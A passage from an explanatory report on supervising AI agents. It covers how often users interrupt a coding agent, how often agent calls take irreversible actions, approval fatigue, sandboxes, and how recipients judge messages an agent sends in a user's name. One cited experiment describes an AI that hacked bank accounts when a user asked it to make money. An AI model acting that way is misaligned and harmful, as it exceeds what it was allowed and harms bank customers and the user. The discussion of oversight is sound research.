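But people mostly interrupted Claude for reasons unrelated to unauthorised acts. They most often did so to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also have taken on harder projects, which need more guidance, and people who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

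The two findings are compatible because someone can stop reading approval requests and still watch the work closely. That can be a sensible way to supervise coding, because a developer can test the result and restore an earlier version. It works poorly for a resignation email, which the agent can send before anyone interrupts.

The study's figures for irreversible actions come from a separate sample of calls through Anthropic's developer service. Claude classified the calls because privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the data. In checks against internal data, Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the 73% of calls that appeared to involve a person is an upper limit. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, where approving every step is less practical.

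Coding dominates the sample partly because software engineers were the first to build and use agents at scale. Sampling individual calls also gives more weight to a programming job with hundreds of small edits than to a restaurant booking that takes five calls.

About 8,000 calls, or 0.8% of a sample of just under a million, appeared irreversible. At that rate, a personal assistant making 200 calls a day would take more than 500 irreversible actions a year. One that mainly handled email would probably take many more.

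These figures are from before auto mode became the default in Claude Code, so fewer users are now asked to approve every action. Anthropic later studied about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026 and found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Few people could carefully review every action over that many hours.

Users would have more attention for other requests if agents stopped asking them to approve harmless actions. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported 84% fewer prompts in Claude Code when the agent could act freely inside a sandbox, a confined area of the computer. A sandbox can contain the effects of a file edit but not those of an email the agent is allowed to send. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often let users choose only between many requests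 and an automatic reviewer they can barely control.

### Whether "my agent did it" repairs the damage

When an agent sends a message the user didn't want, the user has to explain it to the recipient. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) asked people to imagine receiving messages, such as a note of thanks from a close friend. They were told that the sender had used AI, that the sender hadn't, that it was uncertain, or nothing at all. The paper concludes that people form overly positive impressions of senders despite the wide use of AI. Recipients will therefore probably take an agent's email as the user's own words until somebody corrects them.

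A correction may help with an unkind message. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) used messages that apologised or blamed someone, and found that an "AI-assisted" label made them less informative about the sender's moral character. This could weaken an apology, which may be more believable if the user writes it personally.

When an AI causes harm while acting for a user, people assign much of the blame to the AI. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user asked an AI system to make money, and it hacked bank accounts. The 50 participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45. Blaming the AI may therefore reduce a user's share of the blame without removing it. Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) also faulted people for not understanding an AI's limits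 or not walking away from it.

Frequent use of an agent may affect relationships even when nothing goes wrong. In *Social Media Clones*, Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 users of Facebook, X and LinkedIn about AI "clones" that would imitate them online. One imagined clone would chat with friends through the user's profile, and another would decline invitations for the user. Some participants also talked to a working chatbot modelled on a friend.

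Participants found the clones convenient and sometimes comforting, but worried that using them would make people seem less authentic and increase suspicion online. Users also tended to behave more like their clones to avoid noticeable differences. An agent that posts in a user's name could therefore influence how the user behaves, as well as how others see them. This evidence comes mostly from reactions to imagined products, so people might adapt differently in real friendships.

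None of these experiments tested the excuse on someone who had acted on an agent's message. The participants who judged the hacking case had lost no money. A manager who has already offered the employee's job to someone else has more reason to be angry, and can't easily tell a real agent mistake from a convenient story. A log of the user's original request for a draft would make the explanation easier to believe.
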